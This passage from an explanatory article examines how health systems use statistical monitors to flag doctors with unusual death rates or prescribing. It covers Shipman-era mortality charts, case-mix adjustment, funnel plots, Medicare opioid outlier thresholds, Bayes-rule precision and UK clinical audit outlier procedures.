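The difference lay in where the patients lived. Of the 257 who died, 37% did so in nursing homes or private hospitals, compared with 22% of all people who died in West Sussex in those years. The doctors with the largest share of such deaths had the highest mortality ratios, with a correlation of 0.95. Five doctors are very few for a correlation, and one does not fit the explanation as stated, because only 10% of that doctor's patients who died did so in nursing homes. But another 54% died in residential homes, which also house frail older people. Across all five doctors, only 9% of the deaths occurred at home or elsewhere outside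 an institution, whereas Shipman typically killed people in their own homes.

Two experienced family doctors then read the notes of 153 patients for whom the five had signed death certificates. In 114 cases, at least one reviewer would have signed too. In the other 39, neither would have. The certifying doctor's account of the last illness fitted the stated cause of death in only 8% of these 39 cases, compared with 89% of the 114, but only one of the 39 sets of notes contained adequate information about the patient's final illness or most recent care. The reviewers suspected that the nursing homes had kept separate notes and that practices had not printed out everything on their computers.

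Billett and colleagues found no evidence of malpractice. Their review is good reason to think the five doctors were not killing patients on Shipman's scale, though it is weaker evidence about the 39 deaths with sparse notes. The reviewers knew which doctors were under investigation and had no notes from other doctors for comparison. Even this limited inquiry cost several thousand pounds.

Mohammed, who had earlier explained Shewhart's control charts in *The Lancet*, led another investigation into doctors flagged through the inquiry. According to Billett and colleagues, this investigation also linked the high death rates to nursing homes. That link alone cannot clear a doctor, because murdering nursing-home residents would also produce it.

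Researchers in Northern Ireland tried a more collaborative system on 114 practices in and around Belfast, using deaths from 1994 to 2001. They adjusted for deprivation as well as age and sex, sent each practice its own control charts and invited the doctors to discuss them. Eleven practices had unusually high mortality, and the researchers found an assignable cause for each. Six had many nursing-home patients. The other five served very deprived areas and had more illness than the adjustment allowed for.

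That is reassuring about the 11 practices, but it doesn't show that the system would catch a murderer, because the data included no known murderer. The researchers checked the data first, then the case mix, the organization of the practice and the process of care, and looked at individual carers last. This order spares innocent doctors an accusation, but if investigators stop at the first adequate explanation, a murderer with many nursing-home patients might never be investigated.

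### Why age, sex and deprivation were not enough

People usually enter a nursing home because they are already frail. Two 85-year-old women on the same street may have very different chances of surviving the year if one of them lives in a nursing home, even though their age, sex and neighborhood deprivation score are the same.

Suppose that the doctor with 2,000 patients has 40 nursing-home residents among 160 patients aged 75 or over, while an average doctor has 10. Suppose also that 300 in every 1,000 residents die each year, compared with 60 in every 1,000 people of that age who live elsewhere. Among this doctor's oldest patients, there will then be 40 × 0.3 + 120 × 0.06 = 19.2 deaths a year, not 12. That raises the total for all patients from 20 to 27.2. The excess of more than seven deaths a year, without any fault in the care, compares with the roughly ten people a year that Shipman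 was killing in the middle of his career.

The obvious remedy is to count the residents of care homes, but the patient register did not routinely record who lived in one, so Billett and colleagues had to rely on where people had died.

The Imperial team had the same problem on a larger scale. Spiegelhalter and Best report that patients' yearly death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors, even after adjustment for age, and that the data contained very little else about the patients. Statisticians call it *overdispersion* when figures vary more than chance and the known differences can explain. The team estimated how much of the spread came from unmeasured case mix and made the charts less sensitive to allow for it.

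Allowing for unmeasured differences protects doctors with unusual patients, but it also makes murderers harder to detect. In the invented example, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about √20, or 4.5 deaths, and the chart used 5. Suppose the analyst raises the standard deviation to 8 to allow for unmeasured differences. The table ignores chance variation and compares the nursing-home doctor with a doctor who has ordinary patients and murders ten of them a year.

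| | Innocent nursing-home doctor | Doctor who murders ten a year |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 5 | Flagged in year 4 | Flagged in year 2 |
| Standard deviation of 8 | Never flagged | Flagged in year 7 |
| Standard deviation of 5, with residents counted | Never flagged | Flagged in year 2 |

The wider allowance prevents the false alarm but lets the murders continue for five more years, whereas counting the residents prevents the false alarm without that delay. An allowance for unmeasured case mix is therefore a poor substitute for measuring it, although it is better than treating all the doctors as if they had similar patients.

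In December 2004 the Shipman Inquiry recommended a national system for monitoring death rates. By then patients were registering with a practice rather than with an individual doctor, which made one doctor's extra deaths even harder to detect. If 20 deaths are expected among one doctor's patients, ten extra deaths are 2.2 standard deviations above the expected number. In a practice of seven such doctors, where 140 deaths are expected, the same ten extra deaths are only 0.8 standard deviations above it.

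### Funnel plots and unexplained variation

Doctors and hospitals differ in size as well as in the patients they treat. A small practice can have a high rate of almost anything by luck. The *funnel plot* allows for this by placing each practice's rate on the vertical axis and its number of cases on the horizontal one. The limits on either side of the average are wide for small practices and narrow for large ones, which gives the plot its shape. For an average proportion *p* and a practice with *n* cases, the limits that should contain 95% of practices are

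*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If the average is 10%, a practice with 100 cases can be anywhere from about 4% to 16% without attracting attention. For a practice with 2,500 cases, the range is about 9% to 11%.

*Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots* (Hirsch, Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues, 2018) uses funnel plots to compare neurologists and psychiatrists in the Saarland, a small German state. German doctors whose prescribing costs are far above their specialty's average can face investigation, and a financial penalty if their case mix does not explain the difference. Critics say that some patients are now sent to another doctor just to get an expensive prescription. Hirsch and colleagues measured quality instead of cost. A national scheme rates drugs as "standard", "reserve" or "third level" according to the clinical evidence, and they calculated the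 proportion of third-level drugs among 152,583 prescriptions from 56 practices.

About a quarter of the practices were above the upper limit, and about a quarter were still above it after Hirsch and colleagues adjusted for each patient's age, sex, illnesses and number of drugs. They also calculated a measure of overdispersion, which is close to 1 when practices differ only by chance. With 56 practices it should not exceed 1.38, but it was 32.

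They next widened the limits by adding a second variance, τ², for the ordinary differences between practices. In simplified form the limits become

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + τ²).

These limits never converge on the average, however large *n* becomes. Only three practices now lay outside them. As a check, Hirsch and colleagues fitted a *mixed-effects model*, which assumes that practices' underlying tendencies follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. The model moves estimates for practices with few prescriptions toward the average, much as the athlete passport gives more weight to the population when it has few samples from the athlete. They identified two outliers with this model, both among the three.

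The agreement shows only that the two methods make similar allowances, which could still be wrong. The data were anonymous, so Hirsch and colleagues could not visit the practices to learn why they differed. Both methods treat most of the spread between practices as normal, but there is some reason to doubt that unmeasured case mix produced it. Hirsch and colleagues found that the patient characteristics they measured had only small effects, and they cite earlier evidence that individual doctors prescribe consistently across their patients but differently from their colleagues. Much of the extra variation may have come from doctors' prescribing habits, which are what the insurers wanted to know about.

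Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that deviant practices are part of the sample that sets the limits. Defrauded accounts can likewise widen the spread of their own peer group. A few deviant practices have little effect on the limits, but a common questionable habit increases τ² and widens them, which makes the habit look acceptable.

### Crude and adjusted rates in New York

New York State has unusually good data for testing how much adjustment changes the list of outliers. Its health department publishes death rates after coronary bypass surgery and uses a statistical model to estimate each patient's chance of dying from characteristics such as age, sex and other illnesses. Adding up these chances for a hospital's patients gives its expected number of deaths. Marshall and Mohammed (2007), in *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates*, compared 41 hospitals from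 1994 to 2003 using both crude and adjusted death rates.

Crude rates produced 11 signals and adjusted rates produced 10, but only four were the same. Crude rates missed six of the eight cases in which a hospital's adjusted mortality was too high in a given year. Three of the five hospitals with high crude rates looked normal after adjustment. A manager who compared only the total number of signals would not have noticed that most of them were different.

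Adjustment mattered less when Marshall and Mohammed compared each of 27 hospitals with its own past. Ten of the 16 signals in the adjusted charts also appeared in the crude ones. A hospital that takes difficult patients tends to take them every year, so its history already reflects its case mix. Marshall and Mohammed concluded that a hospital can use crude rates for internal monitoring. Missing some signals would matter much more in a search for murderers, but they argued that it is tolerable when the purpose is to learn from the signals that appear.

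The comparison relies on the adjusted figures being correct, but they depend on a model that changed from year to year. The model counted diabetes as a risk factor only in 1994, 1996, 1998 and 1999. It counted being female as a risk factor from 1995 to 2002 but not in 1994 or 2003. Two hospitals with identical patients in different years could therefore have different numbers of expected deaths.

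### Adjusting for what the doctor controls

An adjustment can also remove evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients, each with a 2% chance of dying, and four die. Two deaths were expected, so the mortality ratio is 200. Now suppose the surgeon records an extra illness for half of the patients, and the model doubles their estimated risk. Expected deaths rise to three and the ratio falls to 133, even though the patients and the number of deaths are the same.

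Marshall and Mohammed warn that doctors may pad records to make patients look sicker wherever adjusted results lead to rewards or punishments. In their own data, however, the expected death rate at New York hospitals generally fell over the decade, whereas padding would have raised it. They also saw some evidence that hospitals were choosing lower-risk patients. A surgeon can lower a crude death rate by turning away the sickest people, without operating any better. Case-mix adjustment reduces the incentive to do so, which is a strong argument for it even where doctors can manipulate the records.

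The German study adjusted for diagnosed illnesses and for the number of drugs each patient took. A doctor who overprescribes can make patients look more complicated, and so make the prescribing look more reasonable. This risk was probably small in that study, because the drug count included prescriptions from all of a patient's doctors and had little effect on the results. The risk would be greater if a monitor's only information about a patient came from the doctor being examined. Shipman altered some of his victims' computer records to invent a history of illness, so adjusting for his diagnoses would have raised the number of deaths expected among his patients.

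The safe way to adjust for nursing homes is to count the residents rather than the deaths, because adjusting for deaths can hide an excess. In the invented example, 12 deaths a year are expected among 40 residents. If 20 die, adjusting for the number of residents reveals an excess of eight, which an analyst would miss by setting aside all nursing-home deaths as explained. Even the safe adjustment assumes that the usual death rate in nursing homes is acceptable, and Billett and colleagues point out that care there can be poor.

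Baker later reviewed deaths at a hospital in Gosport, on the south coast, and a document published by the Gosport Independent Panel summarizes his findings. The patients were old and severely ill, and most were unlikely to recover enough to go even to a nursing home, which would explain a high death rate. But staff had given opiates to virtually every patient who died under the department for elderly people, and the case mix could not show whether each of them had needed the drugs.

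Another approach is to choose a measure that depends less on case mix. The Thirlwall witness statement recommends counting events that poor care often causes and that known medical conditions rarely cause. Baker's count of deaths at home did something similar by leaving out nursing homes. Billett and colleagues thought death certificates might be a better guide than death rates when searching for murderers, but saw no easy way to decide how many certificates a doctor should sign. Among their five doctors, the share of certificates that were for patients on the doctor's own list ranged from 39% to 92%, partly depending on how each practice divided its work.

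## Setting the threshold and working out how many flagged actors are innocent

After choosing the peers and adjusting for caseload, an institution must decide how far a doctor's figure can be from the rest before the monitor flags it. The formula used to calculate this limit matters as much as the limit's level, because formulas that look interchangeable can flag very different numbers of people in the same data.

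### Percentiles, z-scores and Tukey's rule

A percentile limit flags a fixed share of the group, however well or badly its members prescribe. That suits an agency that can carry out a certain number of inspections a year. With a z-score limit, such as two standard deviations above the average, the number of flags can vary, but extreme figures raise the limit.

*Tukey's rule*, named after the statistician John Tukey, avoids this problem by using quartiles. A quarter of the group have figures below the lower quartile, Q1, and a quarter have figures above the upper quartile, Q3. The distance between the two is the *interquartile range*. The limit is

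Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1),

or, in a stricter version, the same formula with 3 in place of 1.5. NIST, the US agency for measurement standards, calls a value beyond the first limit a mild outlier and a value beyond the second an extreme outlier. This is the standard formula that Medicare used in its first study of Schedule II prescribers, according to CMS's *Methodology*.

Suppose nine doctors write 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 and 500 opioid prescriptions. The last doctor's z-score is about 2.7, so a limit of three standard deviations misses a doctor who prescribes more than 20 times as much as any colleague. The quartiles are 14 and 22, so the stricter Tukey limit is 22 + 3 × 8 = 46. It would still be 46 if the last doctor wrote 5,000 prescriptions. Extreme counts can distort this limit badly only when they make up about a quarter of the group and start to move the upper quartile.

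Tukey's rule is much more sensitive to the shape of the distribution. The table compares a bell curve with a *lognormal* distribution, in which most figures are small, a few are very large, and the logarithms of the figures follow a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1.

| Limit | Share flagged, bell curve | Share flagged, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 5% | 5% |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 2.3% | 3.7% |
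| 3 standard deviations above average | 0.13% | 1.8% |
| Q3 plus 1.5 interquartile ranges | 0.35% | 7.8% |
| Q3 plus 3 interquartile ranges | about one in a million | 3.3% |

The strictest limit would probably flag none of 10,000 doctors whose figures follow a bell curve, but it would flag about 330 if the figures were lognormal, even if all the doctors were honest. Real opioid prescribing is even more lopsided than the lognormal example, in which the top 1% of doctors would account for about 9% of the total. In the private insurer's records, the top 1% of providers accounted for 49% of the doses.

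An analyst could take logarithms before applying the rule. That turns the lognormal figures into a bell curve, and the strictest limit again flags about one doctor in a million. A doctor then crosses the limit at 112 times the group's median, compared with 6.3 times on the original scale. Both calculations are correct, and an analyst cannot choose between the limits using statistics alone. Someone has to decide how much prescribing is worth investigating, and then check how many doctors the limit flags in real data.

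### Medicare's current method

Medicare now uses percentiles to decide which prescribers receive the letters that the SUPPORT Act requires. It looks for those who prescribe opioids and benzodiazepines to the same patient, a combination that can slow or stop breathing. CMS's *Methodology For Comparative Analysis* describes the version that uses Part D records from July 2024 to June 2025.

CMS first finds patients who received both drugs from the same prescriber for 30 consecutive days. It then calculates two measures for each prescriber:

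- the percentage of patients to whom the prescriber gave both drugs;
- the average daily opioid dose of those patients, in *morphine milligram equivalents*.

The second measure puts different opioids on a common scale. CMS works out the daily dose from the drug's strength, the number of doses dispensed and the days the supply should last, then multiplies it by a conversion factor from the CDC's 2022 guideline. The factor for oxycodone is 1.5, so four 10-milligram tablets a day count as 60 milligrams of morphine. CMS leaves out opioids that have no conversion factor and all buprenorphine products, which doctors often use to treat opioid addiction.

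CMS also excludes patients who had a diagnosis of cancer or sickle cell disease, or a stay in hospice care, during the two years ending in June 2025. It excludes people who were in long-term care during the 12 months under study, and people who were not enrolled in Part D in the six months before. These exclusions achieve much of what a case-mix adjustment would. A family doctor who looks after nursing home residents no longer stands out because of them, and an oncologist's cancer patients do not count. However, this monitor cannot detect dangerous prescribing to any of the excluded patients.

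A prescriber must have given both drugs to at least five patients and opioids to at least ten, and must have at least ten peers in the same state and specialty. CMS also removes anyone whom it or the inspector general of its parent department is already investigating, so the yearly outlier counts it publishes for each state don't include them.

CMS compares the remaining prescribers with their peers and flags as outliers only those in the top 25% on both measures. Until 2023, the threshold was the top 10% on both. The peer groups still come from the specialty codes in the national registry, so the exclusions do little to protect the Greensboro doctor, whose patients are old and in pain but do not necessarily have cancer or live in a nursing home. The dose limits also differed between states and specialties, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Reducing Inappropriate Co-Prescribing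 Behaviors*, so the same dose may make a doctor an outlier in one state but not in another.

### What a falling number of outliers can show

CMS's *Aggregate Data of Outlier Part D Prescribers of Opioids and Benzodiazepines* gives the number of outliers for each year.

| Year | Limit on both measures | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Top 10% | 628 |
| 2021 | Top 10% | 406 |
| 2022 | Top 10% | 322 |
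| 2023 | Top 10% | 247 |
| 2024 | Top 25% | 696 |
| 2025 | Top 25% | 476 |
| 2026 | Top 25% | 344 |

The jump in 2024 follows a change in the definition, which CMS said would "better align with prescribing standards and practices". The expected increase depends on how closely the two measures are correlated. If they were unrelated, the share of prescribers in the top group on both would rise more than sixfold, from 1% to 6.25%. If they ranked prescribers identically, it would rise 2.5-fold, from 10% to 25%. The actual count rose 2.8-fold, but prescribing may also have changed that year. State counts changed by very different amounts, rising from 17 to 47 in Michigan and from 16 to 20 in New York but falling from 7 to 2 in Rhode Island.

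Within each definition, the number of outliers fell, by 61% from 2020 to 2023 and by 51% from 2024 to 2026. A percentile limit moves with the group, so the number of outliers would stay the same if every prescriber halved every dose. The fall therefore does not by itself show that doctors prescribed more safely.

The count can fall for two other reasons. The pool of prescribers may shrink, because fewer give both drugs to at least five patients or have ten peers. If the pool contains 1,000 prescribers and the two measures are unrelated, about 62 will be in the top 25% on both. If half the pool drops below five patients, that number falls to about 31, which would be a real improvement. The two measures may also become less related, so that fewer prescribers are near the top on both, without any patient being safer. The totals alone don't show which of these happened. A change in the rules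 is unlikely to explain the latest fall, because CMS's *Methodology for Comparative Analysis* for the previous year has the same exclusions and limits.

A relative limit can also flag a doctor whose prescribing has not changed. If most of a specialty reduces its doses, the 75th percentile falls, and a doctor with unusually difficult patients may then exceed it by continuing the same treatment.

No one has shown that the letters caused the decline, either. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a US government team that tests federal programs, planned to compare doctors who received letters in January 2020 with doctors between the 80th and 89th percentiles, who did not get one. The office's *A retrospective analysis of targeted letters to outlier prescribers of opioids* (2022) reports that the team could not finish the work because the outcome data were not available in the format it needed.

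A comparison group is essential here, because people chosen for an extreme year tend to be less extreme the next. If the correlation between doctors' figures in consecutive years is 0.7, doctors who are two standard deviations above average one year will, on average, be about 1.4 standard deviations above it the next, even if they receive no letter. Even the planned comparison would have needed to allow for this, since the doctors with the highest figures should fall the most.

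A count of patients above a fixed dose is a better measure of improvement. In 2016, 501,008 people in Part D averaged more than 120 milligrams of morphine equivalent a day for at least three months. By 2021 the number had fallen to nearly 200,000, according to MMIT's *Report Shows Limited Access to Opioid Use Disorder Treatments for Medicare Beneficiaries*, a trade summary of government figures. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Consistently Low Percentage of Medicare Enrollees Receiving Medication* reports that it fell again in 2022. Yet the number of prescribers with what the inspector general considered questionable prescribing stayed at about 100, as in the two years before, so ordinary practice can improve a great deal while the number of suspicious prescribers barely changes.

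CMS has begun to rate Medicare drug plans on a fixed measure of how many patients take opioids and benzodiazepines together. Since January 2025 it has tracked the percentage of patients whose supplies of the two drugs overlap for at least 30 days in a year, and the results will affect the plans' 2027 ratings. If that percentage falls, fewer of the patients it covers are taking the two drugs together for long periods. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Oklahoma's *CMS Tracks High-Risk Medication Combinations with New Part D Quality Measures* (2024) explains the change to doctors.

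Fixed measures still depend on a medical judgment, which can change. The American College of Physicians' *Concurrent Use of Opioids and Benzodiazepines* notes that in 2022 the CDC stopped telling doctors to avoid prescribing the two together and instead advised "particular caution". A regulator can debate that judgment openly, whereas a percentile limit depends on what the doctor's colleagues prescribe.

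### How many of the flags are right

A regulator can't work out from these limits alone how many of the flagged doctors are guilty. That also depends on the base rate and on how often the monitor flags each kind of innocent doctor.

Take an invented population of 10,000 doctors. It contains 100 wrongdoers, 300 legitimate specialists with unusual patients, and 9,600 ordinary doctors. A monitor compares them all with one another and flags 80% of the wrongdoers, 60% of the specialists and 1% of the ordinary doctors. By Bayes' rule, the precision is

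(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.03 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.01) = 0.008 / 0.0356 ≈ 22%.

The top of the fraction is the share of all doctors who are guilty and flagged, and the bottom is the share flagged for any reason. The monitor flags 80 wrongdoers, 180 specialists and 96 ordinary doctors. Specialists make up 3% of the population but 51% of those flagged.

This is quite a good monitor by the usual standards, since it catches four wrongdoers in five and flags fewer than 3% of innocent doctors. If nothing else is known about a doctor, a flag multiplies the odds of guilt by about 29. But those odds started at 1 to 99, so the doctor is still probably innocent. For a known specialist, the odds rise by only a third, because an honest specialist has a 60% chance of being flagged and a corrupt one perhaps 80%.

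Precision also falls sharply when misconduct is rarer. If there were 10 wrongdoers instead of 100 and the flag rates stayed the same, fewer than 3% of flags would be correct.

### Raising the limit

One way to reduce so many false alarms is to raise the limit. Suppose the higher limit flags 50% of the wrongdoers, 40% of the specialists and 0.1% of the ordinary doctors. The table compares this with another remedy, keeping the original limit but judging specialists only against one another, so that the monitor flags 1% of them too.

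| | Original limit | Stricter limit | Original limit, specialists compared separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoers flagged | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Specialists flagged | 180 | 120 | 3 |
| Ordinary doctors flagged | 96 | about 10 | 96 |
| Total flags | 356 | about 180 | 179 |
| Precision | 22% | 28% | 45% |
| Share of flags on specialists | 51% | 67% | 2% |

The stricter limit halves the number of flags but raises precision only from 22% to 28%. It removes the flags from nine in ten of the ordinary doctors who were flagged before but from only one in three of the specialists, so two-thirds of the remaining flags fall on specialists.

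The reason is where each group's scores fall relative to the limit. The flag rates in this example roughly match three bell curves. Ordinary doctors average 0 on the monitor's scale, with a standard deviation of 1. Specialists average 2.7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and wrongdoers average 3.1 with a standard deviation of 0.9. The original limit is 2.33 and the stricter one is 3.09. Both limits are far out in the tail for ordinary doctors, so a small increase leaves very few of them above the limit. For specialists, both limits are near the middle of the group, so many still score above the stricter one.

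Raising the limit further eventually makes precision worse. At 4.5, the monitor flags almost no ordinary doctors, about 35 specialists and 6 wrongdoers, so only 15% of its flags are right. The specialists in the example vary more than the wrongdoers, so the most extreme figures belong mainly to specialists. If the wrongdoers varied more, a very high limit would work better. A corrupt clinic that wants to avoid attention has a reason to keep its figures moderate, while an honest doctor with exceptional patients may see no need to.

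Comparing the specialists separately produces almost the same number of flags as raising the limit, but it finds 30 more wrongdoers. The calculation assumes that none of the wrongdoers is in the specialist group, where a separate comparison could miss them. Even so, an agency with many false alarms should find out which kinds of actors it is wrongly flagging before it changes the limit.

### Measuring more things

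Most monitors use several measures, and the number of flags then depends on how the institution combines them. If each of *m* unrelated measures flags a share *p* of ordinary doctors, the share with at least one flag is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ.

With *p* at 1%, this is about 5% for five measures and 18% for twenty. In the invented population, going from one measure to five would raise the number of flagged ordinary doctors from 96 to about 470. Even if the extra measures flagged every wrongdoer and no additional specialists, precision would fall to 13%.

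A hospital system in the Philadelphia area built a monitor of this type. Slovis, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Design and Implementation of an Opioid Scorecard for Hospital System–Wide Peer Comparison*, describe the quarterly scorecards that it emailed to everyone who had prescribed an opioid in the past year. Each scorecard compared the prescriber with others in the same specialty and division of the system on five counts:

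- opioid prescriptions;
- patients who received an opioid;
- prescriptions for more than five days, for patients not on long-term opioids;
- prescriptions above 50 milligrams of morphine equivalent a day, for the same kind of patient;
- prescriptions above 90 milligrams a day, for patients on long-term opioids.

The scorecard based its outlier limit on 1.5 times the interquartile range. A report to the chief medical officers used three times that limit. In the most recent round, 2,034 prescribers received scorecards and 386 of them, or 19%, were outliers on at least one measure.

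Each measure alone flagged far fewer, from 113 prescribers (5.6%) for high doses in long-term patients to 188 (9.2%) for total prescriptions. If the measures had been unrelated, about 30% of prescribers would have had at least one flag. If they had all flagged the same people, about 9% would have. The actual 19% lies between the two because someone who writes many prescriptions is also likely to have many patients.

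The rates for single measures are also far above the 0.35% that Tukey's milder limit would flag in a bell curve, and not far from the 7.8% in the lognormal example. Skewed data could produce about this many flags even if nobody prescribed badly. All five measures are counts, so a full-time doctor is more likely to cross a limit than a part-time colleague who treats each patient the same way.

Three of the measures start from fixed limits that the hospital system took from medical guidance, but the scorecard compares each doctor's number of breaches with their colleagues' numbers. A doctor in a specialty where most doctors write week-long prescriptions can often breach the five-day limit without becoming an outlier. The hospital system also recalculated the outlier cutoffs every quarter. Slovis and colleagues recognized that as prescribers became more alike, these cutoffs might fall too low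 to be useful.

They acknowledged that pain and hospice doctors may be right to prescribe more than others, and the scorecards carried no penalty. After the first round in one division, the share of prescriptions that exceeded the five-day limit fell from 27.3% to 26.8%, and the share above 50 milligrams fell from 13.1% to 12.1%. The share above 90 milligrams for long-term patients rose from 6.6% to 6.8%. There was no comparison group, so other influences on prescribing could explain changes this small.

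Medicare's inspector general used five measures in an earlier search for questionable prescribers, based on drugs billed in 2009. According to ProPublica's *Inspector General Faults Medicare for Not Tracking Extreme Prescribers*, the search covered nearly 87,000 family doctors, internists and other general physicians. More than 2,200 stood out on at least one measure, such as prescriptions per patient or the number of pharmacies that filled them. The inspector general called 736 of them extreme, which is less than 1% of the doctors covered. This share is far below the hospital's 19% because the limit was much stricter. Even so, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Prescribers With Questionable Patterns in Medicare Part D* says that some of this prescribing may be appropriate.

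An institution can instead require a doctor to be extreme on several measures at once. Medicare requires two, and West Virginia's board of pharmacy requires four out of five. This protects ordinary doctors well, since if two unrelated measures each flag 1% of them, only one in 10,000 will be flagged by both. But a specialist's measures are related, because the same patients raise all of them. If 60% of specialists cross the first limit and nearly all of those also cross the second, the double requirement spares almost none of the specialists who crossed the first. Requiring several measures is another way of being strict, and it has the same weakness. Medicare's exclusion of cancer, hospice and nursing-home patients therefore protects honest specialists more than its two-measure requirement does.

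### Thousands of measures

At one extreme, a monitor can measure everything and show each organization its most unusual results. In *Data-Driven Identification of Unusual Prescribing Behavior*, Hopcroft, Massey and colleagues (2023) did this for 2,369 drugs and all 6,476 typical general practices in England, using six months of prescriptions. For each practice, they calculated each drug's share of all prescriptions for its class and converted that share into a z-score. Every practice received a web page listing the ten drugs on which it was furthest above the others and the ten on which it was furthest below, so every practice was shown as an outlier on something.

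Among the drugs in practices' "higher than most" lists, the median z-score is 5.2. In a bell curve, fewer than one value in ten million would be that high. To correct for the number of measures, a statistician might set the limit at about 4.5 standard deviations, which would give a 1% chance of any false flag among 2,369 measures if each followed a bell curve. These figures are so skewed that this limit would still produce many flags.

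The results for Devon, one of the 106 regional groups into which England then divided its practices, show that a larger z-score can point to a less important difference. Devon's highest was 10.2, for levobupivacaine, a local anesthetic, based on 130 prescriptions out of 20,482 for local anesthetics. That is the largest z-score possible in a group of 106 (105/√106 = 10.2), and it arises when one member prescribes a drug and practically nobody else does. A single prescription for gripe mixture, a remedy for babies' stomach pains, gave a z-score of 8.3. Levofloxacin, an antibiotic, had a lower z-score of 6.6, but a pharmacist would have much more reason to ask about it, because its 1,372 prescriptions made up 29% of Devon's prescriptions in its class, compared with an average of 5% elsewhere.

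Hopcroft and colleagues offer the lists as candidates for experts to review. The lack of a fixed limit is not a serious flaw for that purpose, because each list is short and nothing happens to a practice for appearing in one. A minimum number of prescriptions, like Medicare's minimum of five patients, would remove unusual results based on only one or two prescriptions.

### Catching a murderer within three years

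A threshold is hardest to set when wrongdoers are extremely rare and both kinds of error are serious. In 2008, researchers in Scotland published a simulation of whether death rates could reveal another murderous family doctor like Harold Shipman. The pilot that detected Shipman had estimated a 97% success rate, but that was over seven years and with figures for individual doctors. By 2008, only figures for whole practices were available.

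Nearly 96% of Scottish practices had been open continuously for three years, but only 40% had kept exactly the same doctors throughout. A murderer who knew about the monitoring could also move to another practice before the deaths added up. The researchers therefore allowed three years for the figures to accumulate on the charts.

They then created 75 imaginary practices with 5,400 patients each. To allow for unmeasured case mix, they varied the practices' death rates as much as real Scottish rates varied after adjustment for age, sex and deprivation. They added five or ten deaths a year to one practice and repeated the experiment many times. Finally, they ran the same charts on real deaths outside institutions in 998 Scottish practices to see how many practices would need an investigation.

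The table gives some of the results for deaths outside institutions, where Shipman killed most of his victims. The lower figure in each range is for a murderer in a practice with a low underlying death rate, and the higher figure is for one in a practice with a high underlying death rate.

| Chart | Detects ten murders a year | Detects five murders a year | Real practices flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
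| Cumulative sum, most sensitive setting | 95–100% | 44–96% | 28% |
| Cumulative sum, least sensitive setting | 85–99% | 25–88% | 15% |
| Funnel plot, 95% limits | 82–100% | 8–93% | 3.1% |
| Funnel plot, 99.9% limits | 23–98% | 0.4–55% | 0.2% |

A murderer who kills five patients a year can largely avoid detection by the funnel plot by working in a practice with healthy patients, where the extra deaths only bring the total up to normal. The most sensitive chart does better, but it flags 282 of the 998 real practices. If one of them employed a murderer, investigators would also have to examine up to 281 innocent practices, and each inquiry would have to be confidential, and thorough enough to support a criminal case. The researchers also feared that after years of false alarms, people would ignore a real one.

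Detection depended as much on which deaths were counted as on where the limit was set. A practice of this size would normally have about 59 deaths a year, only about 16 of them outside institutions, so ten murders at home stand out far more when only deaths outside institutions are counted. With 95% limits, the funnel plot detected ten murders a year as little as 9% of the time when the researchers counted all deaths, compared with at least 82% when they counted only those outside institutions. That advantage would disappear if the murderer chose victims in nursing homes.

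Even a chart that worked perfectly over three years might not signal until a doctor who killed ten patients a year had killed 30. The researchers regarded detection that late as a failure of the other safeguards, and wanted the effort to go into examining individual deaths properly.

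## Investigating a flag and checking the monitor

Once a monitor has flagged someone, an investigator has to find out why the figure is unusual. Investigators usually check the data first, then the caseload, then the organization, and only then an individual's conduct. They start with the data partly because an analyst can look for double-counted patients without accusing anyone, whereas an inquiry into one doctor takes up experts' time and can harm the doctor's reputation even if it finds nothing. The later steps also depend on the earlier ones. Nobody can judge whether too many of a doctor's patients died until the number of deaths is right, and a nurse's mistakes have to be judged differently if half the ward's staff were missing.

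Investigators can avoid stopping too early by working out how much of the excess each explanation accounts for. In the invented practice with 40 nursing-home residents, allowing for the residents raised the expected deaths from 20 to 27.2. If 29 patients died, fewer than two deaths remain unexplained, which could easily be chance. If 45 died, nearly 18 remain unexplained, and the investigators would have to look next at the organization and the doctor.

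### The timetable for British clinical audits

National clinical audits compare hospitals in England and Wales on measures such as survival after a cancer diagnosis. The Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP) commissions the audits, and HQIP's *NCAPOP Outlier Guidance* (2025) sets out how they should treat outliers. A result more than two standard deviations from the expected level is an *alert*, and one more than three away is an *alarm*. An alarm for poor performance starts this timetable:

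| Step | Who acts | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Check the data handling and the analysis | Audit team | 10 |
| Send the data to the hospital's lead clinician and ask for errors or a "justifiable explanation" | Audit's clinical lead | 5 |
| Reply in writing | Hospital's lead clinician | 25 |
| Review the reply and decide whether the alarm stands | Audit's clinical lead | 20 |
| Notify the hospital's chief executive and the authorities | Audit team | 5 |

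The steps add up to 13 weeks. The audit then names the hospital in its published results and includes the hospital's reply or notes that it did not respond. It does not delay publication for an investigation. HQIP wants any investigation to have a degree of independence so that others can accept its findings. An eligible hospital's failure to submit data also counts as an alarm, which makes it harder to hide bad results by withholding data.

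*NATCAN Outlier Policy* (Parry, Nossiter and colleagues, 2026) applies this guidance to the national cancer audits. The audits wait for a second consecutive year of alerts on mortality before formally reporting a hospital to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), England's health care regulator, because the risk of a false alarm from a single year is too high. If results followed a bell curve, about 2.1% of hospitals would be between two and three standard deviations worse than average in any one year. If the years were independent, only about one hospital in 2,200 would be in that range two years in a row by chance. But a hospital whose patients are sicker than the adjustment allows for will be there every year, so the rule filters out most alerts caused by bad luck but not those caused by unmeasured case mix.

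The rule also needs separate data for each year. The kidney cancer audit pools five years because the deaths it counts are rare, and the lymphoma audit pools two. With pooled data, consecutive reports would share many patients, and neither audit uses repeat alerts.

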